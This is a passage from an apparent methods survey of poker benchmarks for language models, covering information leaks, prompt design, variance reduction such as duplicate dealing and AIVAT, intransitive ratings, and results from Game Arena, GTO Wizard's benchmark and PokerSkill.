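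Singla and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory directly. In 2026 they had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 play ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament, and ten more with the same cards but no notes. Condition A is the one with notes in the paper's main description but the one without notes in its results table. GPT averaged 130 chips per session in A and 15 in B, while Kimi lost 64 in A and won 45 in B, so it is unclear whether the notes helped GPT and hurt Kimi or did the opposite. None of the differences was statistically significant.

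When researchers replay the same cards with the seats exchanged to reduce the effect of luck, an agent that remembers the first run can predict the cards in the second. In Game Arena, both players see all the cards after each hand, and the same 100 deals are then replayed with the players reversed, so the two runs have to be independent. OS Poker replays each deck in the next hand. This works because the server sends the model only its instructions, its private cards and the public state of the table. If the prompt also included the previous hand, the model could look up the cards that would appear on the flop, turn and river.

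**Identity.** In Vals AI's published examples of reasoning, models refer to opponents by model name, such as Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. A sample hand from Game Arena also shows both models' names. A model may therefore act on what it learned about a rival in training, or treat a copy of itself differently, before seeing that player bet.

Singla and colleagues try to prevent this by replacing opponents' names with aliases such as "Player 3", which stay the same across sessions so that old notes remain useful. However, the example prompt they print lists GPT, Gemini and the others by name. Claude's reply calls Gemini "Player 3", which suggests that the models did see aliases and that the researchers restored the names for print. But Gemini was also third in the prompt's numbered list of players, so Claude may have taken the label from there.

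The table below compares the five environments and Agent Casino. The OS Poker row covers only its hold'em games.

| Environment | Seats | Hands per session | Stacks | History available to agents | Opponents named? | Hidden cards revealed later? | Can agents talk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | 2 | 100 | Reset every hand | All earlier hands in the session | Yes, in the published sample | Yes, after every hand | No |
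| Poker Arena | 7 | 20 | Reset every session | Current hand, statistics, own notes | Aliases | Only at a showdown | No |
| OS Poker | 2 or 6 | Not specified | Reset every hand | Public state of the table | Not specified | Not specified | No channel described |
| Vals AI's Poker Agent | 10 | 100 | Reset every game; no rebuys | Earlier hands in the game | Yes, by model | Not specified | No channel described |
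| dev.fun's arena | Usually 6 | Continuous play | Carry over within a season | Current table, replays | Agents have public names | Not specified | Message with every action, public one hand later |
| Agent Casino | 6 or 9 | Continuous play | Carry over indefinitely | Current table, past hands, statistics | Yes, by chosen name | Possibly, through the deck seed | Yes, live chat |

### What changes when all the cards become public

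Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reveal both players' hole cards after every hand so that the models can learn about each other within 100 hands. The effect is largest when a hand ends with a fold. At an ordinary table, an agent that folds to a bet never finds out whether the bet was a bluff. It has to estimate how often its opponent bluffs from how often the opponent bets and from the few hands that reach a showdown.

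Those showdowns are also a biased sample, because they include only the bets that somebody called, and players call more readily in some situations than in others. In Game Arena, a model can simply count how many of the last 20 river bets were bluffs. This is a good way to test whether a model adjusts to an opponent once it has the evidence, but it doesn't test whether the model can draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

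A player who bluffs successfully at an ordinary table can keep their cards secret, but in Game Arena every bluff becomes part of the opponent's record. This makes bluffing riskier over a session. A model that rarely bluffs there may be cautious in general, or it may be bluffing less because its opponent will find out.

### Rooms that never reset

Agent Casino is a fully persistent room, in which chips, identity and records all last beyond a session. Agents play asynchronously, with each running on its owner's computer and free to join or leave at any time. An agent repeatedly checks the server for changes in the game and has 30 seconds to act on its turn. The server keeps hand histories and each agent's playing statistics, which others can look up.

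Agents keep their chips here, but free chips reduce the pressure to protect a bankroll. An agent receives 500,000 chips when it registers and can claim up to 600,000 more each day. At the lowest stakes, where the big blind is 1,000 chips, the daily allowance equals 600 big blinds. The leaderboard ranks agents by chips, so an agent that plays badly but claims every hour may rank above a better player that claims less often.

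Agents must also post a chat message after every action, and they can publish a "game plan", such as 60% tight-aggressive play and 40% near-equilibrium play. Opponents can read both, but neither has to be true. Researchers can therefore use the room to study whether agents believe what others say about themselves.

The room's method for proving that it deals fairly may also reveal folded cards once a hand is over. Before each hand, the server publishes a digital fingerprint of a secret number called the seed. It shuffles the deck using the seed and any random numbers that the players contribute, then publishes the seed after the hand so that players can check that it wasn't changed. Anyone who can repeat the shuffle can reconstruct the deck, including the cards of players who folded. An agent with the right code could learn as much about past hands as a Game Arena model, while opponents without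 that code would still see only the showdowns.

Researchers also can't be sure what is making the decisions in such a room. The instructions include a placeholder loop for the agent's own logic, which checks whenever it can and otherwise calls. An agent that ran this loop unchanged would never fold or raise, whatever language model its owner named. A later version of the instructions on ClawHub forbids such loops and requires a written analysis for every decision, but it would be hard for the server to verify that a model wrote the analysis.

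ClawHub's *AI Poker Arena* describes a similar room with five levels of stakes, which is unrelated to Singla and colleagues' environment. Agents in that room keep their identity and chips across sessions and can search a database of their past hands, according to Implexa's *ai poker*, a copy of the room's instructions. The operator of such a room can't erase notes that agents keep on their owners' computers, so an experimenter who wants opponents without memories has to run a separate table.

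### How the prompt shapes the results

The prompt contains instructions as well as facts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional players about their prompt, which tells the model to maximise its expected winnings, to play like a solver (a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies) by default, and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. They argue that without a clear goal a model might protect its chips or try to be entertaining, which would make its results a poor measure of its ability.

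Instructing models to play the solver's strategy makes their scores easier to compare, but the scores then depend partly on how well the models follow instructions. A model that plays too cautiously may not know the strategy, or it may know it and fail to follow the instruction. The results also can't show which style a model would choose for itself. To find out, researchers would have to run the same deals with a prompt that gives only the rules and the goal.

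Game Arena prompts models to explain their decisions in terms of pot odds, position and similar concepts, because in pilot experiments they often gave no strategic justification unless asked. A model that mentions pot odds in its written reasoning may therefore be doing so because of the prompt.

In Poker Arena, the instructions affect the scoring more directly. A fifth of each model's score for "prediction accuracy" depends on how often its reasoning contains terms such as "range" or "blocker", yet the prompt tells every model to think in ranges. A quarter of the score for "factual accuracy" depends on stating pot odds correctly, which the prompt already provides. The prompt also gives each opponent's VPIP and aggression factor, so the models don't need to track them. This help is reasonable if the aim is to test how models use good information, but it makes a high score weaker evidence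 that they could have worked out that information themselves.

In OS Poker, contestants submit only a prompt, which the server sends to Claude each time their player has to act. All the players use Claude models except two simple scripted ones. The rankings therefore compare the contestants' prompts and can't show whether Claude plays better than another model.

### Illegal actions

Language models sometimes reply with a bet they can't make or with text that the harness can't read. Game Arena doesn't list the legal actions, so it also tests whether a model can work them out from the rules and the state of the hand. After an illegal action, the model gets one more attempt. If that also fails, the software checks on the model's behalf, or folds if there is a bet to call.

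Poker Arena gives each model a list of the available actions and the minimum bet. If a model doesn't fill in the fields correctly, the harness searches its reply for an action, and if it finds none, it checks or folds for the model. Singla and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of replies needed these fallbacks, or at most about 180 of the 9,115 recorded actions. At dev.fun, agents choose from a list of allowed actions, and the software folds for any agent that runs out of time.

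Forced checks and folds can distort measurements of a model's style. Suppose a model tries to re-raise with a pair of aces but gives an illegal amount twice, so the software folds its hand. Unless the log marks the fold as forced, the model appears to have chosen to fold the best possible starting hand. If this happens often, the model's VPIP and aggression factor will be too low, and a researcher may mistake trouble with the format for caution.

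A hand published by Vals AI shows why the rule for illegal bet amounts matters. A model with 209 chips put in 120 before the flop, then tried to bet 150 with the 89 it had left. Its output stated that this would leave 59 chips, so it had evidently failed to track the 120. The software must have either refused the bet or reduced it to an all-in, but Vals AI doesn't explain which. The model won 467 chips, and Vals AI presents the hand as excellent play. An environment that folds a player's hand after an illegal action would have recorded the same decision as a loss of 120.

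### Environments for training

Developers can also train a model in these environments through reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many hands and its more successful actions become more likely. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL*, an August 2026 description of the company's training software, includes an environment for Kuhn poker. Like the server in the example hand, the environment keeps track of the private cards, the public state and the legal actions. The model can play against itself, so its opponent improves as it does and developers don't need to supply stronger ones.

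Training requires a standard for what counts as a good result. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average when both players play perfectly. If the software compared both players' results with zero, a perfect first player would look slightly worse than average and a perfect second player slightly better. Prime Intellect's software can instead compare each role with its own past results, so a first player that loses 1/18 per hand counts as average for that role, and one that loses less counts as better.

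Developers can't tell from self-play winnings whether the model is improving, because the two copies' results always cancel out. They need a fixed opponent or an exact measure of exploitability, which is practical to compute in a game as small as Kuhn poker. Softmax reports such a measure for Kuhn and Leduc poker.

A leak does more damage in training than in a single test. If the opponent's card appears anywhere in the prompt, the model wins more when it uses that card, so it learns to look there. That habit is stored in the model's weights, and the developers can't remove it by clearing a notebook or starting a new session.

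## How skill is separated from luck

An agent's chip count over a few thousand hands depends mostly on luck. The six-player program Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals. Correcting for luck changes that result to a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, according to the figures in Kim and Sandholm (2026), *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

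### How many hands a result needs

The standard deviation measures how far results tend to stray from their average. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured it over a million two-player hands with a big blind of 2 chips and found 26 chips, or 13 big blinds (bb), per hand. Because good and bad luck partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of hands, reaching 130 bb over 100 hands. The Pluribus data imply about 88 bb per 100 hands at a table of six, so a round figure of 100 bb is realistic.

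Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% interval of ±5 bb/100. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured win rate, and the standard error after *n* blocks of 100 hands is 100/√*n*:

1.96 × 100/√n = 5

n = (1.96 × 100/5)² = 39.2² ≈ 1,540

That is 1,540 blocks, or 154,000 hands. Halving the margin takes four times as many hands.

| Hands | 95% margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±62 |
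| 10,000 | ±20 |
| 154,000 | ±5 |
| 3,840,000 | ±1 |

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5 bb/100, so 154,000 hands are barely enough to distinguish such a player from one who breaks even. Claudico lost to professionals by more, just over 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands, but Burch and colleagues describe that result as on the edge of statistical significance. This is consistent with a standard deviation of 130 bb, which gives a margin of ±9.0 bb/100 after 80,000 hands, about the size of the loss.

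The formula also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of hands in advance. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 agents whose true win rate was zero and checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th. For 61% of the agents, the interval excluded zero at some point, typically after about 59 hands. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a difference that didn't exist. Li and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. Their practical version is only approximate, and in the same simulation it wrongly excluded zero for 10.4% of the agents instead of the intended 5%.

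### Duplicate dealing

Suppose agent X receives a pair of aces and wins 40 bb from agent Y, which holds a pair of kings. Most players would win with those cards, so the evaluator replays the same deck with the seats swapped, and Y wins 28 bb with the aces. X is 12 bb ahead over the two hands, or 6 bb per hand. Both agents held the aces once, so the difference comes from how they played. X won more than Y with the aces and lost less with the kings.

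The saving depends on the correlation *r* between X's results in the two hands. The evaluator needs 1 + *r* times as many hands as with ordinary dealing. If the cards decided everything, X would lose in the replay exactly what it had won, so *r* would be −1 and the luck would cancel out completely. At *r* = −0.5, the evaluator needs 77,000 hands instead of 154,000.

In practice, paired hands rarely play out the same way. X might raise with a king and a jack and play on to the river, while Y folds the same cards at once. The five shared cards then affect only one of the two results, so their luck doesn't cancel. Memory makes the hands differ more. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replay whole 100-hand sessions in Game Arena and note that the models face different situations as their histories diverge. By hand 80, X may have seen Y bluff five times in one run and never in the other, so the same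 cards call for different decisions. The correlation then moves towards zero, though the comparison remains fair on average.

With six seats, swapping two agents no longer balances the cards, because each deck contains six sets of hole cards. If the cards stay with the seats and every agent moves one seat after each hand, each agent gets every set of cards and every position once in six hands. But Agent 2 still acts directly after Agent 1 in all six hands, which matters if Agent 1 is easy to exploit. Balancing the order of the players too would take 720 hands per deck.

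Softmax uses a less demanding method in OS Poker. It plays each deck twice, rotating the table by half the second time, so Agents 1 and 4 trade places, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Softmax says this cancels the luck of the deal within each pair of hands. That is true at two seats, apart from the divergence described above, but at six seats the luck cancels only between agents that trade places. If the aces and kings are in seats 1 and 4, Agents 1 and 4 both get good cards twice, and the other four agents never do. Random seating evens this out only over many sessions.

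### AIVAT: subtracting estimated luck

Duplicate dealing compares two hands, whereas AIVAT corrects each hand separately. Whenever something random happens, such as the deal of a card, the evaluator estimates how good each possible outcome would have been for the agent. The correction is the average of these estimates minus the estimate for the outcome that occurred:

corrected result = chips won + sum of (average estimate before the event − estimate after the event)

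The correction is negative for a lucky card and positive for an unlucky one. The average uses the true probabilities of the outcomes, so the corrections have an expected value of zero. Corrected results therefore have the same long-run average as chip counts, even if the estimates are poor. But poor estimates remove less of the luck, and very poor ones can make the results noisier than chip counts.

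For example, X and Y each go all-in for 100 bb before the flop, and X has an 80% chance of winning. The evaluator uses rather inaccurate estimates of +70 bb for shared cards that favour X and −50 bb for the rest. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 46 bb.

| | X's cards win | X's cards lose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Chips won (bb) | +100 | −100 |
| Correction | 46 − 70 = −24 | 46 + 50 = +96 |
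| Corrected result | +76 | −4 |

X wins 60 bb on average in both versions, but the standard deviation falls from 80 to 32 bb. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the evaluator needs about a sixth as many. Exact estimates of +100 and −100 would remove the luck entirely, making the corrected result +60 either way.

AIVAT treats an agent's own random choices in the same way, so the evaluator must know the probability of each choice. Suppose a program bets a quarter of the time at some decision and checks otherwise, and the estimates are +6 bb after a bet and +2 bb after a check. The average is 3 bb, so the corrections are −3 and +1, which average zero. An evaluator who wrongly believed that the program bets half the time would use −2 and +2 instead, which would credit the program with an extra 1 bb on average every time it reached this decision.

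An evaluator who knows a program's strategy can also average the result of a hand over all the hole cards with which the program might have made the same bets, weighted by their probabilities. This works because the opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way if they had been different.

In Burch and colleagues' experiment, these corrections reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* claims the same reduction, which would cut 154,000 hands to about 15,400. The reduction may be larger when the estimates are good. Li and colleagues found a median 54-fold reduction in variance (the square of the standard deviation) over 71,439 hands that 15 language-model agents played against GTO Wizard's program. Burch and colleagues took their estimates from a very coarse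 version of hold'em, which may explain much of the difference.

Even after the correction, Pluribus's result is somewhat uncertain. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. That is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 9.7, which just includes zero.

### When nobody knows the strategies

GTO Wizard can evaluate a language model in fewer hands because it knows the exact probabilities behind its own program's actions. It doesn't need to know the language model's probabilities. When all the agents at a table are unknown, the evaluator has none of these probabilities and can correct only for the cards. In Burch and colleagues' experiment, correcting for the cards alone lowered the standard deviation by 18%, which reduces the number of hands needed by about a third.

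Kim and Sandholm's figures for Pluribus show how little may be left:

| Method | Standard error after 10,000 hands (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Chips won | 8.8 |
| Card corrections from an earlier method | 8.5 |
| Kim and Sandholm's card corrections | 9.9 |
| The same corrections, with less weight on uncertain estimates | 7.5 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's own probabilities | 2.5 |

Kim and Sandholm report that their weighting reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their own unweighted corrections, which were noisier than no correction. Compared with simply counting chips, the reduction is about 27%. Unequal weights can also bias the result, although Kim and Sandholm estimate that the bias here is small.

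An evaluator could estimate a language model's probabilities by giving it the same prompt hundreds of times. But this multiplies the computation needed for every decision, and errors in the estimates would bias the result, as in the betting example.

The evaluator must also fix the estimates of value before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule by fitting the estimates to the Pluribus hands. For each of the 14 players in the data, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence that the player was a winner and, with different estimates, equally strong evidence that the player was a loser. Li and colleagues show that evaluators can safely update the estimates during a match if they correct each hand with estimates based only on earlier hands.

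### Sessions with memory

The sample-size formula treats hands as independent, but an agent's memory of earlier hands affects how it plays later ones in the same session. Suppose an agent sees two early bluffs, notes that its opponent bluffs constantly, and calls too often for the rest of the session. In another session, it sees no bluffs and folds too often. Each early impression affects dozens of later results, so 100 hands from one session provide less evidence than 100 independent hands.

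If *r* is now the average correlation between two hands of the same session, the variance of the average result over a session of *m* hands is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be with independent hands. With 100 hands and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is 1.99. The evaluator would then need about 306,000 hands for the ±5 interval, and would be overconfident after 154,000, the number needed if hands were independent.

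A block bootstrap takes account of this without estimating *r*. It treats a whole session as one observation:

1. Calculate the agent's result in each session, say 200 of them.
2. Draw 200 sessions at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average of the drawn sessions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

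If the sessions use duplicate dealing, both runs of a deck belong in the same block. Drawing them separately would make the interval too wide, because luck that cancels between the two runs would no longer cancel.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use this method in Game Arena. Their intervals range from ±4 bb/100 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to ±12 for Grok 4, although both models played 180,000 hands, so the number of hands alone is a poor guide to precision. If hands were independent and the standard deviation were 100 bb per 100 hands, the margin would be ±4.6 for both. Grok 4 may have played larger pots, or its results may have varied more from session to session.

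The method needs many sessions that start afresh. In a persistent room such as Agent Casino, an agent's memory may never reset, so even 100,000 hands could count as a single block. Li and colleagues' guarantees don't apply there either, because they assume a fixed agent and independent hands.

### Why a score depends on the field

Removing luck gives an accurate win rate against particular opponents, but the same agent can do much worse against others. Three simple strategies for two-player Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king, illustrate this. All three bet and call with the king, never bet the queen, and fold the jack to a bet. They differ only in whether they bluff with the jack and whether they call with the queen. The table gives each strategy's exact average result in chips per hand when it plays both seats equally often.

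| Strategy | Bluffs with jack | Calls with queen | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against equilibrium play | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Never | – | +1/4 | −1/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| B | Never | Never | −1/4 | – | +1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C | Never | Always | +1/12 | −1/6 | – | 0 | 1/6 |

A beats B because B folds its queens to A's bluffs. B beats C because C calls with queens when B bets kings, while B loses nothing extra in return. C beats A because it calls A's bluffs. If A plays B and C equally often, it wins 1/12 of a chip per hand on average and finishes first. If the field contains four copies of C for every copy of B, A loses 1/60 of a chip per hand on average with the same play.

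Rating systems such as Elo and the related Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. They give each agent a single number and predict results from the difference between two agents' numbers. In Elo, an agent rated *d* points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If A is rated above B and B above C, then A is also rated above C, so the model must predict that A beats C.

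Ratings based on wins also ignore how much an agent wins. In Game Arena, Grok 4 had the third-highest chip profit of ten models but won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Softmax's Elo ladder accounts for margins by converting chips into a share between 0 and 1. But the ladder combines Kuhn, Leduc and both forms of hold'em, so its ratings are valid only if one number can describe skill in all four games.

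Luck can also produce an apparent cycle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two cycles per sample when they drew samples of 1,000 games from their Werewolf results, but none in the full set of 31,472 games.

### Four measures of skill

**Chip profit** shows which agent wins the most chips against a given field. It is the natural measure for a tournament and works at a table of any size, but it depends on the opponents. In Kuhn poker, A wins the most chips in a field with one of each strategy, although it is the easiest of the three to exploit.

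**Win rate against a fixed opponent** can be compared across months because every agent faces the same test. If the opponent is a solver, the test detects only some mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes expected-value mistakes, which lose chips even to an equilibrium player, from frequency mistakes, in which a player uses acceptable actions in the wrong proportions. A, B and C make only frequency mistakes, so all three break even against equilibrium play. GTO Wizard's program doesn't exploit these mistakes either, because it doesn't adapt to its opponents.

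**Exploitability** captures both kinds of mistake in two-player poker, but Li and colleagues note that the exact best response needed to measure it is infeasible to compute in full no-limit hold'em. A researcher can instead train an opponent against the agent. A perfect exploiter could win at least as much as this opponent does on average. Exploitability also describes a worst case, and the agents at a particular table may be far too weak to cause it.

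**Agreement with a solver** avoids the luck of the cards because it scores individual decisions. PokerBench, for example, contains 11,000 situations with solved answers. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* objects that such handpicked situations don't cover the full range of the game. The score can also mislead if it only counts how often an agent picks the solver's most common action. In Kuhn poker, the second player's equilibrium strategy checks the jack two-thirds of the time and folds the queen to a bet two-thirds of the time. A second player who always takes the more common action would score 100%, but the first player can win 1/6 of a chip per hand against them, instead of losing 1/18 against the solver.

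A fairer test would compare how often the agent and the solver choose each action, which requires many samples of the same decision. Even then, a difference need not be a mistake, because a game can have several equilibria. For example, the first player in Kuhn poker can bet every king or none and still play perfectly. An evaluator can compare the two actions' expected values to check whether the agent's choice is worse, but with three or more players those values again depend on how the other agents play.

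## Experiments with two players

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well language models play two-player poker. Kaggle's Game Arena counts the chips that models win from one another, while GTO Wizard's benchmark counts what they win or lose against one specialised program. Of the three models that took part in both, Grok 4 did best in Game Arena and worst against the program.

### Ten language models against one another

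Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose ten models from five companies as of February 2026. Each of the 45 possible pairs played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The pairs played with duplicate dealing, in separate episodes of 100 hands.

The last two columns of the table show what each model did in the big blind when its opponent raised. The rest of the time, the model called.

| Model | bb/100 (95% interval) | VPIP | Folded big blind | Re-raised |
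|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 96% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 89% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 92% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 83% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 87% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 69% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 55% | 44% | 6% |
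| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 81% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 90% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 clearly ranked first in Game Arena, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) also ranked it first in a much smaller test of six models. It won 143 bb/100 there, three times its rate in Game Arena, probably because its opponents were weaker. Second place in Game Arena is less certain, since the intervals for o3 and Grok 4 overlap almost completely.

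Even 46.6 bb/100 is about nine times the 5 bb/100 that a strong professional wins, but professionals play against far better opponents. GPT-5 mini lost more than the 75 bb/100 it would have lost by folding every hand. It lost 68% of all the chips lost by the four losing models, so the ranking partly reflects how well each of the other models took chips from GPT-5 mini.

The best and worst models both played at least 90% of hands, so how often a model enters a hand is a poor guide to how well it plays. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that decisions after the flop explain much of the difference in their results.

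### Why Grok 4 finished third

Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. One of the three was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches, the most one-sided result in the study.

The study reports the share of matches won in each pairing but not the chips won, so it is unclear how much of Grok 4's third-place score came from GPT-5 mini. All pairings had the same length, so a model's overall rate is the average of its nine results, and Grok 4's results add up to 9 × 27.1 = 244 bb/100. Grok 4 could have won all of that from GPT-5 mini, whose own results add up to −854 bb/100, and broken even against the other eight models combined. In that case, Grok 4's score would fall to zero if GPT-5 mini were removed from the field.

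A model can also lose most of its matches against an opponent and still win chips from that opponent overall. If it wins 45% of the matches by 150 bb each and loses the rest by 100 bb each, it gains an average of 12.5 bb per match. Grok 4's style may produce results like this. It re-raised 57% of the time in the big blind, far more than any other model, which makes pots larger. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's success mainly to large wins against weaker opponents.

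### Whether the models adapted

Models can see a record of the earlier hands in each episode, with both players' cards revealed, which gives them enough information to learn an opponent's habits. The published results don't show whether any model did so, because the playing-style figures are averages over all hands and no analysis compares the start of an episode with its end. The chess part of the study does follow games from beginning to end.

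Profits by hand number also wouldn't show whether the models learn, because if both learn equally well, neither gains on the other and the results look the same as if neither had learned. A better test would track one habit, such as how often each opponent folds to Grok 4's re-raises, from hand 1 to hand 100. Researchers can do this with the complete game logs Kaggle has released. To show that the record caused any change, they would also have to run episodes in which the models can't see it.

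### The same models in chess and Werewolf

Eight of the ten models played all three of Game Arena's games. The table ranks only these eight, from 1 for the best.

| Model | Poker | Chess | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 6 | 1 | 1 |
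| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 6 | 8 |

When Google announced the poker tournament on 2 February 2026, the two Gemini models led the chess and Werewolf rankings, and the poker ranking was due two days later. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the Gemini models led all the rankings, but they finished sixth and eighth of ten in the full poker study.

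A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the eight models, it is 0.02 between poker and chess, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. With so few models, even 0.62 could be due to chance. Still, these results don't support treating a poker score as a measure of general strategic ability. GPT-5.2 is in the top three and GPT-5 mini is near the bottom in all three games, which suggests that the games have something in common, but poker rankings would poorly predict the order of the models in between in the other two games.

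Gemini 3 Pro's weakness in poker may also be quite narrow. It raised only 53% of its hands from the button and folded its big blind to 44% of raises, which is far too cautious against a single opponent. Players face one of these decisions in almost every hand, so one bad habit before the flop can ruin a model's poker score even if its general reasoning is sound.

### Against a specialised program

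*GTO Wizard Benchmark* tested language models in March 2026 against a program that plays close to equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds and no record of earlier hands. The results below use AIVAT to remove much of the effect of luck.

| Player | Against GTO Wizard's program (bb/100) | In Game Arena (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | – |
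| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 | +27.1 |
| Folds whenever possible | −64.6 ± 3.3 | – |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | – |

Every language model lost. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 took less than three years, but the best result is still a heavy loss by professional standards. Grok 4 did hardly better than a player who always folds. (That player loses less than 75 bb/100 because the program sometimes folds first.)

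In Kuhn poker, for example, a player can beat a whole field of weak opponents and still lose to such a program. Suppose the first player bets with every card. Against opponents who fold to every bet, it wins 1 chip per hand. Against the equilibrium strategy, it loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice as much as a perfect first player would. The extra loss comes entirely from betting the queen. The equilibrium player folds the jack and calls with the king, so betting the queen wins nothing extra against the jack and loses more against the king. This mistake doesn't show against the weak opponents because they fold even their kings.

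Grok 4's frequent re-raises may work similarly, winning chips from models that respond badly and losing them to a program that responds well. The evidence for this is indirect, and the two experiments also differ in their prompts, stack sizes and access to past hands. Grok 4's result against the program is also rather imprecise. If the ± figures are standard errors, Grok 4 is only about two standard errors behind Claude Opus 4.5.

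Some of the models' losses come from misreading their own cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its starting hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Such an error can affect every later decision in the hand.

GPT-5.3 had other weaknesses that GTO Wizard's program didn't exploit, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents. In the big blind, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant player could fold almost all weaker hands whenever it did. A player who studied GPT-5.3 could probably win more than the 16 bb/100 it lost to the program.

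### Adding structured poker knowledge

Language models can often explain a poker concept correctly and then misapply it in play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) is an attempt to correct this without further training. Before each decision, ordinary code classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then selects matching advice from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand.

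The code also narrows the model's choices. Each class of hand has one budget for betting and another for calling. Every bet uses up part of these budgets, and larger bets use more. A pair of kings with an ace, like Agent 4's in the example hand, starts with 3 units for betting and 4 for calling. A possible flush lowers both. The model then picks from the actions that the remaining budgets allow.

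In April and May 2026, the researchers tested three models against GTO Wizard's program over at least 5,000 hands each. They took the baseline for Claude Opus 4.6 from GTO Wizard's own results.

| Player | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
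| Rules alone, no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

With the added knowledge, all three models' losses fell by about half or more. The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors in one place but calls its intervals 95% intervals in another. If the ± figures are standard errors, the improvement is significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7.

The last row makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the rules. With no language model, the rules did as well as GPT-5.5 did without the rules, even though this version took the first action on the list every time. Only GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill clearly did better. A fairer comparison would replace the model with a random choice among the permitted actions, or with a slightly better fixed rule. Part of the gain may also come from preventing misread cards, which could be tested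 by telling the model what hand it holds without giving it advice.

Li and colleagues point out that all three assisted models lost less than Slumbot, which lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard's program. GPT-5.5 also lost less than Slumbot without assistance. Slumbot's match took place in 2022, possibly against an earlier version of the program, and the comparison doesn't show whether any of these models would beat Slumbot if they played each other.

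None of these studies includes the newest models, such as GPT 6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which appear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work. GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard* page states that no major language model has beaten its program.

### Adapting to different opponents

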